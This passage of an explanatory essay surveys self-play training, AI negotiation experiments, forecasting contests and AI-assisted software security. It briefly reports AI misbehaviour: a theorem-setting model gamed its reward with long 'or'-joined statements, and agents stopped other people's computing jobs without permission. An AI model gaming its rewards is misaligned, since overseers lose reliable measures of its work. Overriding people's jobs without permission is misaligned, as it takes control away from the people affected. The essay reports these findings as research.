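In a longer experiment, each new program had to beat the earlier winners. Over the rounds, the programs did better against human-written opponents they had not faced before, although their behaviour changed less and less. Using up to ten earlier winners as opponents, instead of only the latest, reduced rock-paper-scissors cycles by 77 per cent. In preliminary trials, larger language models did not produce significantly better programs, so there was little evidence that a more capable designer does better in this contest.

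### A model that sets its own problems

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the opponent with a task-setter. A single model writes a short program and an input, and the computer runs the program to find the output. The same model then has to work out a missing part: the output, an input that would produce it, or the program itself. The computer checks the answer by running the code.

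If the solver succeeds on a share r of its attempts at a task, the task-setter earns

1 − r if r is between 0 and 1, and nothing if r is exactly 0 or 1

Suppose the solver makes n independent attempts and has a probability s of succeeding on each. The task-setter's average reward is then

(1 − s) − (1 − s)ⁿ

The subtracted term is the chance that every attempt fails. With eight attempts, the average reward is highest, at 0.65, for tasks the solver gets right about 26 per cent of the time. A task it gets right 1 per cent of the time has an average reward of only 0.07, because all eight attempts usually fail. As the solver improves, old tasks become too easy and the task-setter has to find harder ones.

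The task-setter is therefore not a true opponent. In a zero-sum game it would do best by setting impossible tasks, but here those earn nothing. The solver works through a series of fixed problems that get harder. In *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, Chen and Li (2026) describe a similar pair of models as cooperating, with one proposing theorems and the other proving them. They prove that the number of proved theorems can grow exponentially if the theorems are closely enough connected.

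Starting from one trivial program, this training raised Qwen2.5-7B-Coder's average on coding and maths tests from 40.2 to 50.4 per cent. The best comparable model, trained on 57,000 problems collected by people, scored 48.6. The gain was mostly in maths, although all the practice was in code. Larger versions of the model gained more: 5.7 points with 3 billion parameters, 10.2 with 7 billion and 13.2 with 14 billion. Llama-3.1-8B gained 3.2 points.

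Adjusting the difficulty contributed surprisingly little. When Zhao and colleagues trained the solver but not the task-setter, the average score fell by just 1.4 points. In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) rewarded the task-setter most for tasks the solver got right half the time, and accuracy fell by 2 per cent.

### Repairing software

*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) applied self-play to real software. A single model with 32 billion parameters plants a bug and weakens the existing tests so that they no longer detect it. The model then tries to repair the code, and the original tests determine whether it succeeded. Failed repairs become new bugs to fix.

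After training, the model solved 10.4 percentage points more of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, and 7.8 points more in the harder SWE-Bench Pro. It stayed ahead of a copy trained on bug reports and tests prepared by people. Practising only on bugs saved from earlier runs worked less well than making new ones during training. Once again, rewarding the bug-setter for the right difficulty added almost nothing. The instructions mattered more. When Wei and colleagues simply asked for bugs, the model tended to make trivial one-line changes, such as replacing a 0 with a 1.

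A later attempt had much less success. Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-growth*, ran their own version of the method on Qwen3-Coder-30B. Its score on SWE-Bench Pro rose only from 27.7 to 29.1 per cent, which is about as much as repeated tests of the same model varied. In a smaller trial, the model made four attempts to repair each of 63 planted bugs. It failed every time on 47 and succeeded every time on three. Because the model learns by comparing good and bad attempts at the same task, it could learn only from the other 13.

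Using successful repairs by a stronger model and choosing tasks more carefully raised the score to 31.7 per cent. The most capable model can't be improved with such repairs, because there is no stronger model to supply them.

### Convoluted theorems

Training the task-setter made little difference in short runs. It mattered more in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026), which trained models for about 200 rounds on proofs in Lean. One copy of a 7-billion-parameter model invented easier theorems related to 3,323 target theorems, and another copy tried to prove the invented theorems. When the task-setter was not trained, the prover soon mastered the kinds of problem it set and ran out of useful practice.

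Training the theorem-setter caused a different problem. It learned to earn rewards with long statements that joined several claims with "or". These rose to more than 80 per cent of its output, although they made up less than 10 per cent of the targets. The prover had more problems it could solve, but they did not help it prove more of the targets.

Bailey and colleagues added a third copy of the model, called the Guide, to score each invented theorem for relevance and clarity. This kept the problems short and increased the estimated share of targets that the prover would eventually solve from 65.5 to 67.1 per cent. That 1.6-point gain is small, given that the estimates can vary by about 1.1 points. The prover also needs to keep trying different approaches. With a common alternative training method, it became so predictable that it either always solved a given problem or always failed it,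 which left the theorem-setter with no rewards to learn from.

### When the model marks its own work

Many tasks have no proof checker, so some methods treat a model's most common answer as correct. The model can then learn its own errors, especially as the questions get harder. *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that the share of correct answers in the training data of one such method, R-Zero, fell from 79 to 63 per cent. In VisPlay, a similar method for images, it fell from 72 to 61 per cent over three rounds.

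Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, tested how much the judge matters. Their model wrote small Python programs and predicted their output, at first with about 14 per cent accuracy. A filter admitted only programs that ran without errors and gave the same output twice. With the filter, accuracy rose to 71 per cent when rewards depended on correct answers, and to 67 per cent even when they depended only on how often the model's answers agreed with each other.

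Without the filter, accuracy fell below 1 per cent under either reward. When the reward was for agreement, the solver learned to give the same wrong answer every time. When it was for correctness, training filled up with programs that had no single right output, such as ones whose results changed from run to run. Checking the questions therefore mattered more than checking the answers, at least for this task.

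Even valid questions can become repetitive. *R-Diverse* (2026) describes a "diversity illusion", in which new questions are worded differently but require the same skills, or old types of question return after a few rounds.

### New ability or better use of old ability?

Gains from self-play often stop early. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) reports that Qwen3-4B's average score on four tests levelled off after the third of six rounds. In *MM-Zero* (2026), however, a model for images and text was still improving in its fifth round. One explanation for the plateaus, from *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026), is that a model eventually learns all it can from the problems it generates, and further training only teaches it to imitate itself.

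Self-play may also just make a model more reliable at what it could already do. Researchers test this by giving the original and trained models many attempts at each problem. Suppose training raises the chance of success on each attempt from 5 to 50 per cent. The trained model is ten times as likely to succeed on a single attempt, but with 100 attempts the original model will almost certainly succeed too. If the original model could never solve the problem, it would still fail with more attempts.

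Chae and colleagues ran this test on two models trained with the Absolute Zero method. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the original models did as well or slightly better with many. They argue that self-play cannot produce solutions to which the original model gives zero probability. This limit is less strict than it sounds, because even a chess program that moves at random could play a perfect game by luck. AlphaZero started from random moves and became far stronger than any human. Making a very unlikely solution common is a large gain in ability, and the test can miss that gain only if researchers can run enough attempts to find the solution with the original model.

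The theorem-proving experiment gives some evidence that self-play can take a model further than ordinary training. A model trained without invented problems left 1,346 of the 3,323 target theorems unsolved after 4 million proof attempts. Bailey and colleagues' self-play model solved almost 10 per cent of these, though it made 8 million attempts in total. It also solved more of the targets than a model of the same family with nearly a hundred times as many parameters (671 billion). But the larger model had only four attempts at each theorem, while the self-play model had about 1,600 during training.

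## What has been measured when AI systems compete with one another?

Self-play takes place during training. Once companies release their models, people can also use different models to compete with each other, for example by having them haggle over a price. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 give some idea of how much a person gains by having the better model.

### A week of bargaining at Anthropic

In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees let AI agents trade their belongings for a week. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes how the company's Claude model interviewed each person about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each person then got an agent with 100 dollars to spend. The agents posted offers and haggled on the company's messaging system without consulting anyone.

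Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Employees actually exchanged goods in only one of the all-Opus markets, after its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

| Outcome | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku |
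|---|---|
| Deals per person | about 2 more |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower |
| Chance that an item sold | 7 percentage points higher, possibly by chance |

The average price was about 20 dollars, so using the better model gained a buyer or seller 12 or 13 per cent of the price. In one case, an Opus agent sold a broken bicycle for 65 dollars, while a Haiku agent sold it to the same buyer for 38.

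The employees did not seem to notice a difference. On a scale where 4 meant a fair deal, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. Without knowing which was which, 17 preferred what Opus had got them and 11 preferred what Haiku had. At least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be statistically significant, so the survey would probably have revealed a strong preference but could easily have missed a mild one.

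Every extra dollar a seller received came from a buyer, so the better prices brought a private return without adding a social one. The two extra deals per person might have benefited both sides. But the real market produced 186 deals and the other three averaged 199, so there is no sign that giving everyone the stronger model increased trade.

The stakes were also low. Each person made five or six deals, so better prices would have gained them about 14 dollars in total. Some employees asked their agents to be nice because they were trading with colleagues. If more money were involved, a stronger agent might press its advantage harder, but people would also have more reason to check its deals.

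*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, measured the total benefit to customers in a simulated market for purchases such as meals and home improvements. According to the technology news site DIGIT, 100 customer agents dealt with 300 business agents, and customers did best when the market gave their agents a good way to find suitable businesses. A capable agent may therefore be worth less in a market that is hard to search.

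### Upgrading against a weak or a strong opponent

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 simulated negotiations between a buyer and a seller over quantity and payment. The buyer knew more than the seller about customer demand, and delay reduced the value of a deal. In one set, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and the smaller GPT-5-mini each played both roles, with 240 negotiations for each pairing. The table shows the buyer's share of the combined profit.

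| Buyer | Against GPT-5-mini as seller | Against GPT-5.2 as seller |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 41.9% | 35.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.3% | 37.9% |

A buyer who upgrades from GPT-5-mini to GPT-5.2 gains 10.4 percentage points against the weaker seller but 2.7 against the stronger one. A seller who upgrades gains 6.7 points against the weaker buyer and 14.4 against the stronger one. If both upgrade, the buyer ends up four points worse off. Combined profit was about the same whether the two sides used the same model or different ones, so upgrading one side mostly moved money to it from the other.

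The buyer gained far more by moving ahead of an equal rival than by catching up with a stronger one, while the seller gained far more by catching up. Under the Elo formula, the two gains would be equal for the same change in rating. But the formula gives the chance of winning, and these gains are shares of the profit, so it need not apply. GPT-5.2 did well as a seller partly because it held out longer before agreeing.

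An earlier experiment also found that the seller's ability mattered more than the buyer's. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine older models haggle over the prices of real electronics, vehicles and homes. Changing the buyer's model altered the average discount by at most 2.6 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was the seller, while changing the seller's model altered it by up to 14.9 points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer. In Anthropic's market, by contrast, the better model was worth about as much to buyers as to sellers.

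Zhu and colleagues also compared three weaker models with DeepSeek-R1, one of the best negotiators they tested. When buying from DeepSeek-R1, the weaker models paid 1 to 2 per cent more than DeepSeek-R1 itself did, and when selling to it, they accepted 7 to 14 per cent less. A seller's profit would fall by a much larger percentage than the price. If goods that cost the seller £80 would have sold for £100, a price 14 per cent lower cuts the profit from £20 to £6. These percentages come from only the 39 cases that every pairing completed. The average price was over a million dollars, so the results mostly reflect sales of expensive property.

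Measuring how the benefit of greater ability changes as ability grows requires comparing more than two models. Zhu and colleagues therefore tested six sizes of Qwen2.5, from half a billion to 32 billion parameters. Larger versions tended to get better prices as both buyer and seller, whether they faced each other or DeepSeek-R1. Bargaining skill had not clearly levelled off by 32 billion parameters, but current models are far more capable than any of those tested.

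Some of the weaker models' losses came from unforced mistakes. In Liang and Xu's experiment, 19.2 per cent of negotiations involving the weakest class of models ended in a contract that lost money for one side, although the instructions forbade this. The rate was 0.6 per cent for the middle class and zero for the strongest. Checking whether a contract makes a loss is close to a fixed problem, and further ability would no longer improve the results. The strongest models also achieved 98.9 per cent of the largest possible combined profit, before the cost of delay, compared with 91.0 per cent for the weakest. This gain was social, but only about one percentage point of it remains.

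### Does general ability predict who gets the better deal?

Among models from the same company, the more capable one usually did better, but this pattern was much less reliable across companies. Liang and Xu ran 1,440 negotiations between the leading models of three companies and found that results depended heavily on the role each model played. The figures below are averages over each model's two opponents.

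| Model | Share of profit as buyer | Share of profit as seller |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro (Google) | 67% | 48% |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 55% | 43% |
| Qwen3-Max (Alibaba) | 60% | 27% |

Qwen3-Max did better than GPT-5.2 as a buyer but much worse as a seller, so a single rating for bargaining skill would mislead a company choosing between them. Gemini-3-Pro tended to open with aggressive demands, but when two copies negotiated, the demands offset each other and the buyer got 54 per cent. Testing a model only against itself would therefore hide its advantage over other models.

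Bargaining position mattered more than the model's size or maker. Liang and Xu told both agents how much each side would lose by waiting. In negotiations between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, the buyer's share was about 67 per cent when delay hurt the seller more, and about 26 per cent when it hurt the buyer more. Changing the models moved the buyer's share by at most 17 points, so a stronger model did not make up for a weaker bargaining position.

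Instructions can also affect results, but the evidence is mixed. Liang and Xu cite a competition, organised by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, in which AI agents held 182,812 negotiations and the strategy in their instructions appeared to be a central influence on results. In Anthropic's market, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no clear effect once Anthropic adjusted for the higher asking prices of people who gave that instruction.

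All these negotiations were short. Liang and Xu's averaged about three rounds, and Anthropic's market lasted a week. A company that buys from the same supplier every month could learn the habits of the supplier's agent, much as Jeffery Xiong learned to beat Leela. Over repeated dealings, the measured advantage of a stronger model could shrink, or it could grow if the stronger model also learned faster.

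### Accurate forecasts and winning forecasts

Forecasting tournaments combine a fixed problem with a contest. *FutureEval Spring Results* analyzes a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus, where a typical question was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter of 2026. The forecasts do not affect Tesla's deliveries, but an entrant's prize depends on how well the other entrants do. Metaculus offers $5,000 for a season of its main public tournament, the Metaculus Cup, and $175,000 a year to developers of forecasting bots through *FutureEval*.

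Suppose 300 unrelated events each have a 70 per cent chance of happening. One forecaster always says 68 per cent and another always says 66. Using the squared-error score described earlier, where lower is better, they would average 0.2104 and 0.2116. Hardly anyone who used the forecasts would notice the difference. Yet the first forecaster would finish ahead about 87 per cent of the time. (Metaculus scores forecasts differently, but its prizes can reward small improvements in the same way.)

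AI systems finished first and second in the summer 2026 Cup, and AFP reported that no AI had won the contest before. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) lists standings from 20 August, when a bot called laertes had 661 points and the best human had 621. De Neufville, who works with a company that makes AI forecasters, nevertheless compares these tournaments to exhibition games rather than strict tests.

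Most people who enter the Cup forecast only some of the questions, which makes a bot's rank hard to interpret. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, one of Metaculus's own bots ranked 33rd against 1,130 people in the spring 2026 Cup, in the top 3 per cent. It also ranked 33rd against the 54 people who had forecast most of the questions. Everyone ahead of it was therefore among those 54, and beating the other thousand or so people is only weak evidence of its accuracy.

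Metaculus also compares bots with professional forecasters on the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the scores of a team of bots against a team of ten professionals, where a score of zero would mean that the two teams did equally well.

| Season | Bots' score per question against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
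| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The summer result is a statistical tie. Wilson reports a p-value of 0.935, which implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, so either team could still be better by up to about six points. The 20-point gap a year earlier was much too large to be due to chance, which means the bots have clearly gained on the professionals.

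Four of the ten professionals finished ahead of every bot in the summer tournament, even though, with 274 bots entered, one had a good chance of reaching the top by luck. The bots' performance also varied a great deal. A team of all 274 scored 12.1 points per question below the professionals, while a team of the ten best scored only 0.3 below them.

General ability seems to explain much, but not all, of this progress. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) writes that the best AI forecasters are mostly specialised systems from start-ups, with general models such as ChatGPT and Claude only about six months behind. If so, a forecasting company has to keep improving its system to stay ahead of models that anyone can use.

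The results do not yet show whether more intelligence would make forecasts much more accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect a tie because they think trained people are already close to the limit, but we would also see a tie if the bots were about to overtake the professionals. If the gap stayed near zero for several more seasons, that would support the idea of a limit, while a growing lead for the bots would count against it.

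### One agent each, or one agent for everyone?

Agents that serve different people may also have to share something, such as a budget or a calendar. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested this in 77 simulated scenarios in which people's requests conflicted but sensible compromises were available. In one arrangement, each person had a separate agent, and the agents could message each other. In another, a single coordinator served everyone. The study usually ran each arrangement 20 times per scenario.

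The next table shows the results for Anthropic's Opus 5 and the less capable Sonnet 5. The first two rows give the value achieved as a percentage of the best possible. The third gives the percentage of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without another patient losing theirs.

| Task | Sonnet 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Opus 5, separate agents | Opus 5, coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
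| Sharing a computing budget | 12% | 32% | 30% | 64% |
| Merging code before a deadline | 78% | 93% | 81% | 92% |
| Booking urgent clinic patients | 65% | 74% | 71% | 84% |

When the agents shared a computing budget, separate Opus agents did about as well as a single Sonnet coordinator, so dividing the work cancelled out the benefit of the better model. For merging code, the better model made almost no difference under either arrangement.

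Agents had trouble with the computing budget partly because they left decisions to each other. As teams grew from four to sixteen, the share of Sonnet agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 per cent. Agents running on OpenAI and Alibaba models instead stopped or shrank other people's jobs without permission about four to seven times per run, while Opus agents never did. Runs with such interference usually produced more total value, though the people whose jobs were stopped might have objected.

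Better instructions often helped more than a better model. In the clinic, Paliskara and colleagues told the agents to insist on a same-day appointment, use information from relatives and book before ending the call. These instructions raised the success rate of separate Sonnet agents from 65 to 92 per cent, while an Opus coordinator without them reached 84 per cent. But the researchers wrote the instructions after studying the failures, and people who share a real calendar may not know what will go wrong.

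These percentages measure the return to the whole group. Every agent in a team used the same model, so the experiment does not show what one person would gain by bringing a stronger agent than everyone else's. That person might get more of the budget, even if the group did no better.

Using the same model for every agent can cause problems, because identical agents with the same information tend to make the same choice. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents saw the same record of past results and could complete up to eight jobs. Groups of Gemini agents completed 5.0 jobs on average. The average rose to 7.3 when each agent also received a different number, but only to 5.5 when all nine received the same number. The different numbers gave the agents a reason to act differently.

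## Would rivalry between equally able AI systems keep returns high?

The agents that haggled over an employee's broken bicycle may never deal with each other again, but the companies that build such agents compete for years. If those companies stay close to each other, more intelligence might remain valuable to each of them however capable AI becomes. The argument has four steps:

1. Several AI systems, or the companies that develop them, are about equally able.
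2. Each one's reward depends on doing better than the others.
3. When one improves, the others adapt or catch up.
4. Each of them therefore always has a reason to become more able.

Gwern makes part of this case in a reply to Naam, arguing that a small advantage can bring a large reward when competitors are close. Fogelson and colleagues, discussing what AI developers gain by investing, write that if ability has no upper limit, "the return to scaling is durable, and investment is a moat". If there is a limit, a developer that outspends its rivals gets "only a transient advantage". In the four-step argument, returns stay high because no developer keeps its lead, whereas the richer developer that Fogelson and colleagues describe profits from a lasting one.

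The four steps also leave out cost. Fogelson and colleagues use a standard formula to calculate that halving a language model's rate of mistakes takes about 90 times as much computing power in training. If each halving brings the same advantage over a rival and the reward stays the same, developers will eventually stop paying for the next one. They have kept paying because revenue has grown quickly enough to justify the spending. The rivals may also run out of room to improve, as top correspondence chess players nearly have.

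### Can one developer pull away?

Developers of cheaper models that anyone can download have often matched the most expensive models in less than a year, according to Fogelson and colleagues. This is good evidence that AI developers have stayed fairly close in ability, but the gap may widen. Some new methods help more when a developer has more computing power. A company can also keep its best methods secret, and it might use its AI to design a better one.

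An invented example shows how a small lead could shrink or grow. Suppose one company's AI is 100 Elo points ahead of its rivals. Each year the company extends its lead by using the better AI for research, and loses part of the lead as rivals copy its methods. If research adds 30 per cent of the year's starting lead and copying removes 50 per cent, the lead shrinks to about 11 points after ten years. If research adds 50 per cent and copying removes 30 per cent, it grows to about 619 points.

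If one system led its rivals by 619 rating points, another point would be worth about a ninth as much as between equals, both to the leader and to those rivals. The leader could still use more intelligence on fixed problems, such as designing drugs.

### Could rivals agree to stop?

In the raffle version of Tullock's contest described earlier, two equal rivals made £25 each by competing fully and £49 each by agreeing to hold back, but one who broke the agreement made £81. Now suppose they compete for a new prize every year, and go back to full competition for good once either breaks the agreement. Let p be how much a rival values next year's profit compared with this year's, allowing for the chance that the contest ends. Keeping the agreement pays if

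49 ≥ 81 × (1 − p) + 25 × p

This is true when p is at least 0.57, or at least 0.87 if a rival can hide a breach for four years. Agreements are therefore easier to keep when each side can see what the other is doing. A new training method is much easier to hide than a new data centre. If one breach could produce a lead that nobody could close, the threat of renewed competition would do little to deter it.

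Extra ability still has value, since a rival could gain £32 in the first year by breaking the agreement. The rivals have only stopped paying for that ability. A merger would also remove the temptation to break the agreement.

If rivals stopped competing, whether everyone else benefited would depend on what the competition had been producing. Investors would lose little if high-speed traders stopped buying faster links, but customers could lose a lot if AI companies stopped improving their products.

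### Attack and defence as both sides invest more

Software security is a good test of the argument, because attackers and defenders can often use the same AI models and each side adapts to the other. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, worked out what happens when both sides search harder for flaws in a program. They count zero-days, which are flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender does not. Suppose a program has N flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds and repairs D. If the two sides search independently, the expected number of zero-days is

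A × (N − D) / N

The table applies this formula to a program with ten flaws. The last two columns show the effect of one side finding one more flaw while the other side's total stays the same.

| Flaws each side finds | Zero-days | Zero-days the attacker would add | Zero-days the defender would remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

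Equal ability alone does not keep returns high. The two sides are equally able in every row, but the value of extra ability changes with how many flaws they find. When both find few, extra ability is worth much more to the attacker than to the defender, because the defender has probably missed whatever the attacker finds. Eric Rescorla's 2005 argument that defenders gain little by looking for flaws is true in this first row. Extra ability is worth more to the defender when both sides find most of the flaws, and it is worth nothing to either once both can find all ten.

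The table also shows how gains can cancel. When both sides go from finding two flaws to finding eight, the attacker has 1.6 zero-days both before and after, even though each side had good reasons to improve along the way.

States can waste effort in a similar way. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage, because modest forces then deter an attack. They do worst when attack has a moderate advantage, because deterrence takes heavy spending and any war is large.

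The defender's eventual advantage in software comes from being able to cover everything. A wall along half of a border is of little use, because an invader can go round it, but a wall along the whole border may stop an invasion. Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together produce this pattern:

- attackers can exploit gaps while investment is low
- defenders can eventually cover every point
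- full cover at a point stops an attack there
- an attack that fails at every point fails altogether.

Missile defence probably does not meet these conditions, because interceptors sometimes miss and would get in each other's way if a defender tried to fill the sky with them. If a defender fires two interceptors at each missile, and each interceptor has an 80 per cent chance of hitting, 4 per cent of the missiles get through, which is four out of 100 or 40 out of 1,000. The attacker therefore benefits when both sides buy more. Swarms of drones might favour the defender in the end, since drones can hover, coordinate and take on several attackers in turn.

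The software calculation assumes that nobody adds new flaws, that every flaw takes the same effort to find, and that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. If both sides use the same AI model, they will probably find many of the same flaws, which favours the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that the general pattern holds when discoveries overlap or become harder to make. But their model has only one round, so it leaves out the time between finding a flaw and repairing it.

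Zero-days are also only one measure of who has the advantage. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that people may instead judge it by how much damage attacks do or how difficult they are to carry out, and expresses doubt that a single verdict would be useful.

### Is Firefox running out of flaws?

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox web browser, argues in *The zero-days are numbered* (2026) that the flaws in its code are finite and that defenders are entering a world where they "can finally find them all". In early 2026 its developers used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to find security flaws and fixed 22 of them in one release. A release in April fixed 271 more, which an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model, had found.

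Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports 423 security fixes in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Some of the flaws were 15 or 20 years old. Mozilla rated 180 of 271 flaws as high severity, though an attacker would usually have to combine several flaws to take over the browser.

The increase from 22 to 271 suggests that the defender gained a lot from a better model. Mozilla had also improved the software that directs the models and was running many searches at once, which probably explains part of the increase.

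These figures do not show that Firefox is running out of flaws. Showing that would require a fall in new discoveries while the search kept improving. In May, Mozilla acknowledged that it had not yet found every existing flaw in the code. In *finding bugs that frontier models miss*, Category Labs sees little reason to think that AI models have found even most of the bugs in widely reviewed software. The company used formal proofs to find bugs in the Monad blockchain that leading models had missed in its trials.

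Mozilla had seen no flaw that an elite human researcher could not have found. If so, the gain came mainly from reducing the skilled human work that an expert-level search requires, rather than from AI understanding the code better than experts do. Mozilla expects this reduction to help defenders most. Previously, an attacker could spend months of skilled work finding a single flaw that the defender's automatic tools would probably miss.

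Better design can also make an attacker's intelligence less useful. According to Mozilla's logs, the AI repeatedly tried to break out of the browser's protected area by a route that an earlier redesign had closed, and every attempt failed.

### What a machine-checked proof rules out

Once a computer has checked a proof that no input can cause a certain error, a cleverer attacker gains nothing by looking for such an input. Until recently, these proofs took too long for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs use. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

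The proofs cover only 239 test routines that feed data into the libraries, for inputs under 64 megabytes, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They show that the resulting programs would finish without a crash or memory error on a mathematical model of a computer with a RISC-V chip and the Linux operating system. They do not show that a library always gives the right answer, or that it is safe when another program uses it differently than the test routines do.

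Chips of the x86 family are much more common than RISC-V chips and harder to model. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents what Leip believes is the first published proof to cover a complete program of a common type on x86 Linux. Such proofs may therefore become less limited to RISC-V.

Flaws can also lie outside what a proof covers. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes tested a verified data-compression program and found a memory error in the software that Lean programs depend on to run.

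Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part is deciding what to prove. For example, a bank might prove that its payment program follows the written requirements and still lose money because nobody wrote down who may approve a payment. Intelligence remains useful for choosing the requirements, even when there are no mistakes left to find in the code.

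### New code and human users

Firefox keeps changing, so its developers add flaws as well as removing them. Suppose they add 20 a month, and a search at the end of each month finds a share f of all the flaws present. The number left after each search eventually settles at

20 × (1 − f) / f

A monthly search that finds 10 per cent of the flaws leaves 180, one that finds half leaves 20, and one that finds 90 per cent leaves about two. The defender can never stop searching, because new code keeps adding flaws, but a defender who already finds 99 per cent of the flaws each month would gain almost nothing from a better search.

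Greater ability would continue to help if new flaws were harder to find than old ones. Mozilla warns that AI-written programs could become too complicated for people to understand, and that bugs could grow more complex as fast as bug-finding tools improve.

In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) also expects AI-written code to increase the need for verification, but suggests that AI could prove its own code correct. A small, verified program would check each proof, and the AI would have to try again if it had made a mistake. Mozilla plans to have AI examine each code change as developers add it, which could catch many new flaws before they reach users.

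Other weaknesses come from people's mistakes rather than flaws in the code. An administrator may leave a private database open to the public, or an employee may give a password to someone posing as a colleague. Garfinkel and Dafoe's calculation leaves out attacks that deceive people, and a proof about a program cannot prevent them. Training and better procedures can make these mistakes rarer, but organisations keep hiring new staff and changing their systems. Becoming better at persuading people might therefore keep helping attackers even after they can find no more flaws in the code.

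### When speed or access matters more

Defenders also have to act on what they find. More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort, and users then had to install the new version. Mozilla normally keeps detailed reports private for several months after a fix, to protect people who are slow to update.

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result matters in practice only if companies invest in defence. A small hospital with old software and no security staff gains little from an AI that finds flaws, because it has nobody to fix them.

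Early access to a model can matter as much as the model's ability. Mozilla used Mythos Preview before it was widely available, so it could search for flaws with a better model than most attackers had. That advantage may be temporary, since attackers can use the same tool to find flaws. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how to tip the balance towards safety as an open question.

Two AI systems with the same general ability may not be equal rivals in security either. Fogelson and colleagues observe that one model might help attackers find flaws, while another helps defenders repair them or detect intruders.

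When every model is close to the best possible performance, defenders cannot rely on having a better one, so the outcome depends on whether the task favours attack or defence. In some fields, even a better model may not be enough to defend against an attack. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example of an AI that excels at predicting proteins but may still struggle to find a cure for a toxic agent developed with a weaker model.

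The next table lists conditions under which the marginal return to intelligence would stay high, fall, or be replaced by a return to something else.

| Condition | Marginal return to intelligence |
|---|---|
| Rivals stay close, the better one takes the reward, and both can still improve | Stays high for each, though their gains may cancel |
| New flaws get harder to find as AI improves | Stays high for attackers and defenders |
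| Rivals agree to hold back | Stays high for a rival who breaks the agreement, but investment falls while it lasts |
| Both sides are close to perfect play | Falls, because most contests end level |
| One rival gets far ahead | Falls for the leader and for those far behind |
| Defenders can find nearly every flaw, old or new | Shifts from attackers to defenders, then falls for both |
| Proofs rule out a whole class of flaws | Falls for finding those flaws, but stays high for deciding what to prove |
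| Defenders find flaws faster than they can repair them | Falls for defenders, who gain more from extra staff and faster updates |
| One side gets the best models first | Depends less on reasoning than on how long the other side has to wait |
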